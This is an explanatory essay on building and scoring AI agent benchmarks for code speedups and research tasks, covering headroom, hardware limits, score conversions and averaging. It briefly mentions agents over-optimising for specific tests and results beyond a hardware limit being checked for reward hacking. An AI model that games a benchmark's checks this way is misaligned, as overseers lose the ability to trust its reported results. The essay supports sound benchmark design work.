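Software projects record each change to their code as a *commit*. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project. If a developer once made a program faster, a benchmark builder can restore the version from just before that change and ask an agent to make it faster. The old version is the starting system, and the developer's change serves as the reference and proves that at least one improvement exists.

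GSO finds such changes by running code. A language model first scans the history of popular projects for commits that look like performance work and gathers the surrounding discussion. A model then writes performance tests for each candidate, and the pipeline runs them on the code before and after the commit. One test has llama.cpp, a program for running language models, generate replies to real chat prompts. The tests also check that both versions give equivalent outputs. The pipeline keeps a commit if it brings a significant gain on several tests, and people remove candidates with weak tests or results they cannot reproduce. This left 102 tasks from 10 codebases.

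The agent receives the old code, a build script and one performance test. The instructions, which Epoch AI's *GSO* reprints, tell the agent not to over-optimise for the specific inputs in that test. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed across all the tests.

In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) start with pull requests from nine Python projects and filter them. They keep a request if its description contains words such as "speedup", it changes the program's structure, and it leaves the project's tests alone, since a change that edits tests may also alter what the program does. Next they run the project's existing tests and require at least one to exercise the code the expert changed. These tests become part of the validity gate. For each task, they then write a separate script that runs the slow operation,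 and keep the task only if the expert's change saves more than twice the standard deviation of the measured runtime. This leaves 498 tasks.

According to OpenHands (2026), writing the scripts took nearly 200 hours, or about 24 minutes for each task that was kept. Ma and colleagues had also tried having a language model write the scripts from the expert's change, but those scripts did not consistently reproduce the claimed gain. GSO avoids this problem by discarding generated tests that show no gain.

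*SWE-Perf* (2025) also takes its tasks from popular open-source projects, but it measures both correctness and speed with the projects' own unit tests, which are small checks of individual functions that developers generally try to keep quick. The builders ran each test 20 times before and after the expert's change, removed outliers and kept the task if a statistical test supported a gain of more than 5%. The instructions point the agent to the functions it should speed up, so it has less to find out for itself than on SWE-fficiency.

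Chen and colleagues re-ran the expert changes from all three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the median effect.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it times | Smallest gain for inclusion | Median change in runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | tests written by a language model | speedup of 1.2 (1.1 for some tasks with few tests) | −54.20% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | scripts written by people | twice the standard deviation | −56.04% |
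| SWE-Perf | 140 | existing unit tests | 5% | −0.03% |

On the first two benchmarks, the typical expert change more than halves the runtime. On SWE-Perf it makes almost no difference, and 101 of the 138 tasks that ran had a median change within five percentage points of zero. The comparison is slightly unfair because SWE-Perf reports a statistically cautious estimate of the gain, while the others report the gain itself, but this can hardly explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the unit tests put too little load on the code the expert improved. A developer's change can be valuable but barely improve the chosen objective. Many of these gains also disappear on other machines.

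### Published research results

Machine learning benchmarks can take their objectives and references from published papers. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a problem, a dataset and a metric, and uses the best published result as the reference. One task is to answer short mathematical word problems from the SVAMP dataset, where the metric is accuracy and the reference is 94.2%.

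Lupidi and colleagues started from public leaderboards of research results and kept datasets whose record was set between 2020 and 2025. They confirmed each score in its source paper and checked that the paper had used the same metric and the same training and test split, since a score from a different test set would be a meaningless target. If they found a better result, they used it as the reference instead. This gave them about 100 tasks, from which they chose 20 that were tractable and accurate.

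Agents get only the task description and the data, with no starting program, and have 24 hours on one graphics processor. The 14 agents in the paper beat the published result on 4 of the 20 tasks, but only 1.58% of all results did so. The models behind them, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, were old in February 2026, so these numbers probably understate what current agents can do.

A published record is likely to be hard to beat if many groups have competed for it, but on a neglected dataset it may be one group's first attempt. The score alone doesn't show how much competition there was, so it is a poor guide to how much room is left to improve.

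### Bounds on headroom

*Headroom* is the distance between the best known result and the best possible one. For an objective to be minimized, the headroom is b − f*, where b is the best known value and f* is the best possible value. Designers rarely know f*, but they can often bound the headroom from both sides. A proof that no solution can go below L means the headroom is at most b − L. If someone later reaches a better value b′, the headroom was at least b − b′.

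No packing can fill more than 100% of a rectangle, so the expert's 87% left at most 13 percentage points of room to improve, and probably less, because awkward shapes rarely fit together perfectly. GPT-5's 47% was 40 points below the expert's result, and therefore between 40 and 53 points below the optimum. The problem could therefore measure a good deal of progress by models.

Compression has no comparably useful upper limit on headroom, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given file. Later records do give a minimum. Rhatushnyak's 2017 entry was 3,039,943 bytes smaller than Mahoney's of 2006, so the headroom in 2006 was at least 17%. On the 1 GB file that the prize has used since, four winning entries between 2021 and September 2024 each gained between 1.0% and 1.6%, the last reaching 110,793,128 bytes, according to the Hutter Prize. These steps may be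 small because the prize pays for any gain of at least 1%, which gives contestants a good reason to submit as soon as they pass that mark, before somebody else does. The small gains are therefore weak evidence that little headroom remains.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which leaves at most 5.8 points of improvement over the SVAMP reference. If some of the dataset's official answers are wrong, an agent that answers every question correctly will score below 100%.

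### Hardware limits

Runtime has an unusually informative bound, because manufacturers publish how fast their chips can calculate and move data. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use this to score kernels, the small programs that carry out individual computations on a graphics processor. Their benchmark has 235 problems from 124 AI models and comes from NVIDIA, which makes the processors. If a kernel has to perform F arithmetic operations and move D bytes, and the chip can manage at most P operations and B bytes per second, the minimum runtime is

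T_SOL = max(F/P, D/B).

SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' shorthand for a hardware limit. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can calculate and move data at once.

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani et al., 2026) describes the tool that computes these limits and gives an example with two consecutive matrix multiplications. The arithmetic takes at least 0.82 microseconds on an NVIDIA H100. If the program writes the intermediate result to main memory and reads it back, it moves 2.03 MB, which takes 1.00 microsecond and sets the limit. If it keeps that result on the chip, it moves only 0.99 MB, which takes about half a microsecond, so the limit falls to the 0.82 microseconds needed for the arithmetic.

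The estimate of headroom therefore depends on what the analyst allows the program to do. On one set of test problems, merging steps in this way revealed up to 7.8 times more headroom than analysing each step separately. Other refinements reduce the estimate. A chip has limited space for keeping data close at hand and may need to fetch some of it repeatedly. Accounting for this roughly doubled the minimum runtimes, with increases of up to tenfold. Counting every idle part of the chip as room for improvement is less accurate still, because some computations spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and no kernel could keep the arithmetic units busy.

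Lin and colleagues convert the limit into a score. If T_b is the runtime of a baseline and T_k that of the submitted kernel, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

The baseline scores 0.5 instead of the usual 0, and a kernel at the hardware limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. NVIDIA's own optimising agent had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit.

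Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over the plain reference code and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as the reference code and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware required. A large speedup may therefore reflect slow starting code more than a good result, which is a strong reason to report the distance to a limit wherever one exists.

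The limit isn't absolute, because it applies to a particular way of doing the calculation, and another method may need less arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found that reordering the multiplications in one component of a DeepSeek model roughly halved the number of operations. The tool also uses only the dimensions of the data, so it doesn't account for shortcuts that exploit repeated values. The limit can also be unreachable, since a chip that slows down to avoid overheating can't run at its published speed. When a kernel appears to beat the limit, Lin and colleagues check both their calculation and the kernel, because the likely explanations are a wrong limit and reward hacking.

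They also retire a problem once its baseline gets close to the hardware limit, treating it as solved and no longer evaluating new submissions. Most other benchmarks couldn't adopt this rule because they have no estimate of the best possible result.

### When agents overtake the reference

Where no such bound exists, designers usually measure progress against the best human result. This works well while agents are far below it. When Shetty and colleagues published GSO in 2025, every model they tested succeeded on less than 5% of tasks. Later that year, GSO (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%. In the results from Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44%, followed by Opus 4.6 at a high reasoning setting with 42% and GPT-5.5 with 40%. They include no Opus 5 or GPT-6 models, so the best agents of late 2026 may well score higher.

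SWE-fficiency reports its results as a fraction of the expert's speedup. If the expert makes a program 5 times as fast and the agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24 on that task. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score in the paper, 0.225. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed 0.348 for MiniMax M3.

Agents look closer to the experts than these figures suggest when each task is judged by the best of several submissions. Chen and colleagues took 450 tasks from the same two benchmarks, all with references that had held up on several machines, and found the best result for each among ten public submissions. That result matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks (85.3%), with 30 of 39 on GSO and 354 of 411 on SWE-fficiency. On 449 of the 450 tasks, at least one submission was faster than the original program.

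Part of the difference comes from pooling ten submissions, which is much more generous than judging one. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 alone beat the expert on 258 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, just over half. Its overall score was only 0.155 because SWE-fficiency's formula gives great weight to a few very bad results. Neither finding is wrong, but a low average is not evidence that agents cannot match the references.

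On most of the 66 remaining tasks, agents came close to the expert's speedup. The best submission typically reached 85.3% of it on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency. Chen and colleagues found that the best submission used the same general type of optimisation as the expert in 32 cases, so choosing the right approach was often not enough. They think the agents tended to find a useful improvement and then stop before applying it thoroughly.

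A task may still have room for improvement after an agent beats the expert reference. The expert was a developer improving a project and presumably stopped once the change was worth merging. For nearly all of these tasks, nobody knows how much faster the program could be. Partly for this reason, Ma and colleagues let SWE-fficiency give credit above the expert's level, hoping the benchmark would stay useful after agents surpassed the experts.

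Chen and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger references. The best agent submission so far would be an obvious candidate. Lin and colleagues already use agent-written kernels as baselines and may replace them with faster ones. After each replacement, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless someone recalculates the old ones. A benchmark could avoid this by always scoring against the original reference and publishing the best known result beside it.

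### Headroom that nobody can reach in time

Suppose a benchmark gives an agent eight hours to beat the Hutter Prize record. The record can almost certainly be improved further, since contestants beat it twice in 2024. But the current record holder's program uses 99% of the permitted running time of about 50 hours, so an agent that started from this program could not complete one full test in eight hours. It could test changes on a 10 MB sample, which might take half an hour per run, but a 1% gain on the sample might not carry over to the full file. Most agents would probably finish where they started, so the benchmark could not rank them.

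This task has an excellent objective, but it fails because measuring a result takes too long for an eight-hour budget. The designer could give agents several weeks. A quicker solution is to require submitted compressors to finish in ten minutes. The best known result under that limit would be worse than the prize record, and the headroom would be a different quantity, but an agent could measure its progress dozens of times in eight hours.

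How much of the headroom is within reach depends on the agent as well as the budget. In 2025, Shetty and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on GSO with written plans that described the expert's optimisation, including which files to change. The expert's commit showed that the improvement was possible, and the plan removed most of the difficulty of finding it, but the model still succeeded on only 5.7% of tasks with one attempt each. Within about a year, other models were passing more than 40% of the same tasks without a plan. A task on which every agent scores zero can therefore be worth keeping, provided the benchmark has enough easier tasks to separate agents in the meantime.

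Designers can learn what is achievable in a given time only by having somebody try, because no proof or hardware limit can show it. The ten submissions that Chen and colleagues pooled show that some improvement was possible on all but one task in GSO and SWE-fficiency. AIRS-Bench lacks such a check for the 16 tasks on which agents fell short of the published record. Unlike the agents, the researchers who set those records were not limited to 24 hours on one processor, and Lupidi and colleagues suspect that more time or compute would have helped on some tasks. Giving human experts the same machine and deadline, as Wijk and colleagues did for RE-Bench, would show which of the 16 records they could match in a day.

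## Converting raw measurements into bounded or unbounded scores

Results from different tasks usually come in different units. In Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks released in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 70.67% accuracy on the hardest group of images in a bird-recognition task and 41.28 decibels of image quality in a task about faster video generation. Averaging those numbers would be meaningless, and neither shows on its own whether the agent did well. A *normalised score* converts each raw measurement to a scale that all tasks share, usually with the baseline at 0 and the reference at 1. The designer still has to decide how credit grows between those points and whether it continues past the reference, and either decision can change which agent ranks first.

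### One archive, several scores

In the compression task, the baseline is 30.0 MB, the expert's reference is 24.0 MB and the agent's archive is 22.5 MB. Let J be the agent's result, J_base the baseline and J_ref the reference. The *linear score* is the agent's improvement as a fraction of the expert's:

(J − J_base) / (J_ref − J_base) = (22.5 − 30) / (24 − 30) = 1.25.

The agent saved 7.5 MB and the expert saved 6 MB, so the agent scores 7.5 / 6 = 1.25. The same formula works when higher values are better, because both differences become negative and the signs cancel. A *capped score* gives no credit for beating the reference, which here is the expert's result, so the agent's capped score is 1.

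The *log-ratio score* compares proportional changes instead of differences:

ln(J_base / J) / ln(J_base / J_ref) = ln(30/22.5) / ln(30/24) ≈ 1.29.

The expert shrank the files to 80% of their starting size, which scores 1. Shrinking them by the same proportion again would score 2, and the agent scored 1.29. A *clipped score* gives credit beyond the reference up to a stated limit, so with a limit of 3 the agent's score stays at 1.29.

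Rank and percentile compare agents with each other, so they need no baseline or reference. The table compares the agent with the four others from the earlier example. An agent's percentile is the share of the other agents that it beats.

| Archive (MB) | Linear | Capped | Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | Rank | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 5 | 0 |
| 26.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 4 | 25 |
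| 23.5 | 1.08 | 1 | 1.09 | 3 | 50 |
| 22.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.29 | 2 | 75 |
| 20.0 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.82 | 1 | 100 |

Suppose a sixth agent uses a much better method to reach 12.0 MB. Its linear score is exactly 3, and its log-ratio score is about 4.1, which clipping reduces to 3. Its capped score is 1, the same as the 23.5 MB archive's. The new result also moves the 22.5 MB archive down to third place and the 60th percentile, even though that archive hasn't changed.

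The linear and log-ratio scores differ so much at 12.0 MB because a file can't be smaller than zero bytes. This caps the linear score at 5, the score for an empty archive, whereas each halving of the file size adds another 3.1 points to the log-ratio score, without limit. For quantities that should grow, such as throughput, the linear score can become very large, and taking the logarithm slows its growth.

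Results worse than the baseline also need a rule. A 33.0 MB archive, for example, has a linear score of −0.5. Dong and colleagues set a floor at 0, which seems reasonable when the user can keep the old compressor. MLRC-Bench, a set of seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions, uses a scale with no floor or upper limit. In Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogued results, the mean scores of seven agents range from 0.075 to 0.171, so adding an upper limit would probably change little. Allowing negative scores is more useful than allowing unlimited high ones, because negative scores distinguish an agent that often makes things worse from one that changes nothing.

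### Where the logarithm comes from

Dong and colleagues derive the log-ratio score from two requirements. The first is that the unit must not matter, so megabytes and bytes should give the same score. The score can therefore depend only on the ratio x = J/J_base. The linear score also meets this requirement, but the second requirement rules it out.

The second requirement is that successive gains must add. Suppose an agent shrinks the files from 30.0 to 24.0 MB and then from 24.0 to 19.2 MB. Both steps multiply the size by 0.8, so together they should earn twice the credit of one. On the linear scale they earn 1.8. In general, if f is the score, the requirement is

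f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

Setting x and y to 1 gives f(1) = 2f(1), so f(1) = 0 and an unchanged system scores 0. Repeating the same gain n times gives f(xⁿ) = n·f(x), which also holds for fractional n. If f is also continuous, the only solutions are f(x) = k log x. Choosing k = 1/log(J_ref/J_base) gives the reference a score of 1.

The mathematics is sound, but the second requirement is a judgement about value. Someone who pays for storage by the megabyte saves 6 MB from the first step and only 4.8 MB from the second, so the linear score suits them better.

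Researchers report speed both as runtime and as speedup, and a log-ratio score has the practical advantage of being the same for either. The library function from earlier runs in 80 milliseconds at first, 25 in the expert's version and 20 in the agent's. A linear score is 60/55, or 1.09, when computed from these runtimes, but 3/2.2, or 1.36, when computed from the speedups, which are 3.2 for the expert and 4 for the agent. The log-ratio score is 1.19 either way, because the logarithm of a speedup is the logarithm of the runtime ratio with its sign reversed.

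Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, so Dong and colleagues use them for runtimes and contest scores but use the linear score, with a floor at 0 and a clip at 3, for quantities they consider to have no natural zero, including Kaggle metrics. For AlgoTune, they set the baseline at a speedup of zero and use log₂(1 + speedup), which gives a score of 1 to a solver as fast as the reference and 3 to one seven times as fast.

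### An expert who barely tried

The derivation determines the functional form of the score, but the score's size still depends on the reference. If the expert in the compression task had reached only 29.9 MB, the agent's 22.5 MB archive would have a log-ratio score of ln(30/22.5)/ln(30/29.9), or about 86, instead of 1.29. Its linear score would be 75.

If this were one of ten tasks and the agent matched the reference on the other nine, its average would be 9.5. An agent with a 23.5 MB archive would score 73 on the same task. To reach the same average despite a one-megabyte difference in archive size, it would have to far surpass the experts on all nine other tasks, scoring nearly 1.5 points higher on each.

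On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's speedup is only 1.001. An agent that doubles the program's speed would score about 690 on this task, compared with 0.43 on a task where the expert made the program five times as fast. According to Dong and colleagues, the task with the 1.001 speedup would alone make up a third of the total score if scores had no limit. For their own analysis, they kept only the 430 of 498 tasks on which the expert's speedup was at least 1.2.

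A clip limits how much a flawed task distorts the average, but it doesn't fix the task. With the 29.9 MB reference, every archive smaller than about 29.7 MB scores 3, so all five agents in the table tie and the task is effectively pass/fail. Dong and colleagues treat frequent clipping as a sign of a weak reference, and they would replace the reference instead of adjusting the clip. They saw frequent clipping on four of the 13 tasks in their Terminal-Bench experiment.

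Even with sensible references, a clip at 3 times the reference's logarithmic gain allows very different raw speedups across tasks, because it stops credit at the cube of the reference's speedup. The limit is a speedup of 1.73 if the expert made the program 1.2 times as fast, and 125 if the expert made it 5 times as fast. The clip is therefore generous on tasks where the expert found a lot and rather tight where the expert found little, even though the agent may have the most left to find on those tighter tasks.

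### The conversions on the same runs

Dong and colleagues also compared the conversions on real data from the released ALE-Bench runs, again treating models released by the end of 2025 separately from later ones. For the scores that need anchors, the baseline was the human contestant at the bottom quartile and the reference was the median contestant. The last two columns of the table show, for the later models, how well each ranking agrees with the models' contest ratings and how well rankings from random halves of the tasks agree with each other. In both columns, 1 is perfect agreement.

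| Score | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Agreement with contest rating | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 2 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Log-ratio, no limit | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Log-ratio, clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Percentile | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The linear score couldn't separate the leaders in either group. On one ALE-Bench problem, contest scores span four orders of magnitude, and a linear scale gives such scores an enormous range of credit. The top two of the 40 tasks (5%) accounted for 79% of the total linear score but 11% of the log-ratio score, not far above the 5% they would account for if every task counted equally.

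The linear score does better than this suggests when all the models are compared. Its rankings from random halves of the tasks agreed with each other almost as well as the log-ratio's did, so it is weak mainly at distinguishing the best models.

Percentiles gave reasonable tiers, but they depend on which other models are in the pool. Adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs. This can happen because a new model that scores between two others on one task widens their percentile gap on that task without changing it on the other tasks. A vendor could presumably improve its flagship model's ranking by releasing a few mediocre models that score between the flagship and a rival on tasks where the flagship leads.

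Dong and colleagues call the limit of 3 a convention and find that its exact value matters little. It took effect on only 4% of runs, and agreement with the contest ratings stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 for every limit they tried, from 2 to no limit. Without a limit, however, the earlier top ten merge into a single tier. They also tried scoring the proportional gain over the baseline without a reference. This removes the problem of weak references, but agreement with the ratings fell to 0.89 at best.

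The evidence favours a clipped log-ratio for this benchmark, but the contest rating isn't an independent measure of ability, because it comes from the same runs on the same problems. Clipping also doesn't work for every kind of data. MLE-bench lost a tier when scores gave credit for margins above gold, even with the same limit of 3.

### Cap, clip or no limit

A cap makes sense when results beyond the reference have no added benefit, as with a controller that only has to respond in time. It also makes averages easier to interpret. An average capped score of 1 means that the agent at least matched the reference on every task. Without a cap, an agent that scores 3 on one task and 0 on another averages 1.5 despite failing half of its tasks. Uncapped scoring also gives the most credit to the results that most need checking, since a result far beyond a good expert's is sometimes a discovery but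 often a bug or reward hacking.

The price of a cap is saturation, as with the later ALE-Bench models, and the only remedy is a new reference.

An unbounded score can keep separating agents after they pass the best humans, for as long as the objective can improve. This matters most in research, where one extraordinary result can be worth more than many modest ones. A compressor that reached 12.0 MB would matter more than ten that reached 23.5 MB, but a score clipped at 3 can't distinguish it from one that reached 15.0 MB. However, a single unusual task can make an average of unbounded scores unreliable.

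Clipping scores at a limit above the reference still gives agents some credit for beating it, while limiting how much any one task can raise the average. With a limit of 3 and n tasks, one task can add at most 3/n to the average, or 0.075 on a benchmark of 40 tasks. Clipping seems the best default for ranking agents if the references are strong. A benchmark with only one task has no average to distort, so its designer might as well publish the unclipped score or, better still, the raw measurement in megabytes.

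### Contest ratings and medals

ALE-Bench's official score, called *performance*, is a rating based on a submission's place among the original contestants, typically about 1,000 per contest. It replaces the raw result, such as the length of a delivery route, and uses neither a baseline nor a reference. Epoch AI charts each model's average *performance* by default and offers contest rank as an alternative.

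Converting raw scores to a value based on rank removes the units but also introduces a cap. In ALE-Bench, performance depends only on rank, so an agent that beats the contest winner by 1% gets the same value as one that beats the winner by 50%. The average can rise only until an agent wins every contest. Imajuku and colleagues present ALE-Bench as a benchmark that will keep working after AI surpasses human experts, but past that cap only the raw scores, which can keep rising, could show further progress.

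AtCoder also combines each contestant's performances into an overall *rating*. It designed the rating to discourage people from entering only when they expect to do well and to encourage risky strategies, so one exceptional result can raise it a great deal. Imajuku and colleagues recommend using average performance for AI systems instead. In their results from mid-2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical averages, 832 and 833, but Gemini's rating was 1,373 and Claude's was 1,197. Gemini had reached at least 1,600 on two of the 40 problems and Claude on none.

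OpenAI's o3 had a lower average performance than the human contestants but a higher rating (1,456, against their average of 1,414), so whether it was better than the average contestant depended on which score was used.

Kaggle contests are harder to combine, because each uses its own metric. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) reports the raw scores, but its headline result is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. It applies Kaggle's own rules, which set the medal thresholds by the number of teams. In a contest with 90 teams, the top 36 earn at least bronze, the top 18 at least silver and the top nine gold. With 2,000 teams, the thresholds are the top 200, 100 and 14. The aim is for a given medal to reflect a similar level of achievement in every contest.

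In raw terms the medals are anything but evenly spaced. *MLZero* (2025), which describes a system for automating machine learning, lists the thresholds for a number of MLE-bench contests, including these three:

| Contest | Median | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising cacti in aerial photographs | 0.9991 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.9808 | 0.9864 | 0.9867 | 0.9874 |
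| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | 0.5996 | 0.6921 | 0.7648 | 0.9791 |

In the cactus contest, the medal thresholds are identical to four decimal places, so at that precision an agent wins either gold or nothing. On a linear scale with the median at 0 and gold at 1, a bronze medal scores 0.85 in the toxic comments contest but only 0.24 in the pizza requests contest. Medals reflect how many teams did as well, while a linear score reflects how far the metric moved, and either seems a defensible way to compare the contests. In a fourth contest, on classifying leaves, lower values are better and the gold threshold prints as 0.0000, so a log-ratio score with gold as its reference would be useless.

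Gold, silver and bronze medals also count equally toward the headline figure. In October 2024, the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview with a harness built for Kaggle contests, won medals in 16.9% of its attempts. Gold medals made up 9.4 of those percentage points, silver 4.1 and bronze 3.4. If every medal had been bronze, the score would still have been 16.9%. Chan and colleagues wanted a demanding measure with a ceiling near what the best humans had achieved, and pointed out that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. That was a good argument for a cap in 2024, when agents were far below it.

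### Scores that approach a ceiling

Bespoke Labs chose a compromise between a clip and no limit. In AutoResearchExam, the score keeps rising with every improvement but never passes 1, because each further step earns less. The designers first measure progress u, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the reference, and then convert it to

reward = u / (1 + u).

The reference therefore scores 0.5, a result with twice the reference's progress scores 0.67, and one with three times the progress scores 0.75. Some tasks reserve scores from 0 to 0.1 for results weaker than the main baseline, which shifts these numbers slightly. NVIDIA's score for GPU code, which is based on hardware limits, has the same form, but the baseline, rather than the reference, scores 0.5.

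How Bespoke Labs compute u depends on the metric:

- If the metric can take any value, positive or negative, u is the linear score without its negative part.
- If it is positive and has no upper limit, like a speedup, u is log₂(1 + the linear score).
- If it has a best possible value, u = log(d₀/d) / log(d₀/d_ref), where d₀, d and d_ref are the distances from that value to the baseline, the agent's result and the reference.

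The last formula gives more credit for the same step when the agent is closer to a perfect score. Raising accuracy from 0.85 to 0.95 cuts the distance to a perfect score from 0.15 to 0.05, a factor of 3. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the distance from 0.90 to 0.80, a factor of 1.125. On the logarithmic scale, the first improvement is about nine times as large. Whether it is nine times as hard depends on the task, but most people who have worked on such systems would agree that it is harder.

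If a compression task uses the last formula with zero bytes as the best possible size, u equals the log-ratio score. The 22.5 MB archive then gets a reward of 0.56 and the 12.0 MB archive gets 0.80. If the designer instead treats the inverse of the size as a positive metric without a limit, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.74. This choice, which few readers would notice, keeps the order the same but shrinks the gap between the two agents by about a fifth.

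This curve also works somewhat better than a clip when the reference is weak. With the 29.9 MB reference, the five agents from the table score between 0.91 and 0.99 and stay in the right order, whereas the clip gives them all a 3. But differences that small would barely affect an average with other tasks.

FrontierSWE, Proximal's benchmark of very long software tasks, changed its scale in September 2026. It previously published a dominance rank, which orders agents by how they perform against one another. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the new version scores each of its 34 tasks from 0 to 100%, runs every model five times per task and reports the mean. The leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five trials.

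Ranks have the same weakness as percentiles, since an agent's rank can change when another agent is added. A score from 0 to 100% is meaningful even if only one agent has attempted the task, and it can show that the whole field has improved. But the tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in another language, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather-forecasting model. The mean counts 50% on the git task and 50% on the weather task equally, though they are hardly the same achievement.

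Changing the scale also means new scores can't be compared directly with older ones. To avoid this, Dong and colleagues propose freezing a dated baseline and reference for each task. Because runtimes change with hardware, they would rerun both programs on the machine that tests the agents and use only the ratios. To make scores from two versions of a benchmark comparable, they suggest running a few old agents on the new tasks. When they treated an easier and a harder half of ALE-Bench as two versions, using three such agents gave accuracy within 1 to 3 points of rerunning every old model.

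### What one point means

Suppose three yearly versions of an agent reach 24.0, 19.2 and 15.36 MB on the compression task, each 20% smaller than the last. Their log-ratio scores are 1, 2 and 3, so progress looks steady. Their linear scores are 1, 1.8 and 2.44, so progress seems to be slowing. Their compression ratios relative to the baseline are 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95, so progress seems to be accelerating. A capped scale gives all three versions the same score, so progress seems to stop after the first year.

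All four descriptions are correct about the archives, but none shows whether the agent's ability is growing steadily, because ability has no known interval scale. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, as one degree Celsius does at any temperature. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Archive size has a stronger scale than either, since 12 MB is half of 24 MB. But to make a claim about ability, we have to infer skill at compression from archive size, and then usually infer a broader talent for engineering from that skill.

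Those links can be fairly loose and still support claims about order. If one agent's archives are consistently smaller than another's, it is probably the better compressor. Claims about amounts would need the links to be almost exact, and there is little reason to think they are. An engineer could beat an ordinary compressor by 20% by installing a better one that already exists, while a gain of little more than 1% on the Hutter Prize file is a new world record. Equal steps in file size, or in its logarithm, therefore don't correspond to equal steps in skill.

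Chess-style ratings use a unit with a fixed meaning, but it measures the odds of winning, not the margin. In the usual formula, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, whatever the level of the two players. A program that beats a rival by a tiny margin in every contest will therefore have an enormous lead in rating, though the two are almost equally good. That suits chess, where winning is most of what people mean by being good at the game, but the size of the margin matters to an engineer who wants a shorter delivery route.

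Statistical models that place many benchmarks on one scale have a subtler version of the problem, because they assume a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. With the usual S-shaped curve, raising the chance of success from 50% to 73% takes one unit of ability, and raising it from 73% to 88% takes another. Those steps are equal because the modeller chose that curve. Another rising curve might fit the data about as well but space the agents differently, even if their order stayed the same.

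Time horizons have a natural zero and a familiar unit, but treating them as amounts of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimated time horizons of just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, the gain between these two consecutive versions would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Taking logarithms avoids this conclusion but turns the exponential trend into a straight line, and nothing in the data determines whether hours or their logarithm measures "real" ability.

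This may not be permanent. Early thermometers disagreed too, and physicists eventually found a theory of temperature that let them correct the instruments. Nobody has such a theory for AI ability, and benchmark designers add to the difficulty by choosing new tasks that separate the current models. The apparent rate of progress can then change because of the tasks rather than the agents.

The objection is weaker against improvement-scored tasks than against most benchmarks, because the raw results of these tasks often matter in themselves. "The archive is 25% smaller" and "the program runs four times as fast" are true regardless of what anyone thinks about ability, and a company can calculate what they save in storage or electricity. That calculation may even give the right conversion from raw results to scores for a particular user.

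Every conversion here that keeps rising with improvement also preserves the order of agents on a single task, while caps and clips can only add ties. If one agent is at least as good as another on every task and better on some, no reasonable conversion will rank it lower. When each agent wins on some tasks, the ranking can depend on the conversion. Suppose that on two compression tasks with the usual baseline and reference, one agent reaches 12.0 MB on the first and makes no improvement on the second, while another reaches 20.0 MB on both. The first agent has the higher average on an unlimited log-ratio scale, 2.05 to 1.82, but the second is ahead on the linear, capped and clipped scales. A benchmark's designers can check whether their own ranking changes in this way by recomputing it under several conversions, which takes almost no work if they have kept the raw measurements.

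## Combining scores from many tasks into one ranking

Designers also have to choose how to combine results from separate tasks, and that choice can reverse a ranking even when every task uses the same scale. Speedups are the simplest case because they have no units and need no normalisation. Suppose agent A doubles the speed of four programs, while agent B achieves speedups of 16, 2, 1 and 0.5 on the same programs. B left the third program's speed unchanged and halved the fourth's.

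### Three means

For n speedups s₁ to sₙ, the three usual averages are:

- arithmetic mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- geometric mean: (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean: n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ)

| Mean | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 4.9 | B |
| Geometric | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Harmonic | 2 | 1.12 | A |

The harmonic mean suits someone with a fixed set of jobs that used to take equally long. Suppose the four programs took 16 minutes each, or 64 in total. A's versions take 32 minutes in total, so A's overall speedup is 64/32, or 2. B's versions take 1, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, or 57 in total, so B's overall speedup is 64/57, or about 1.12.

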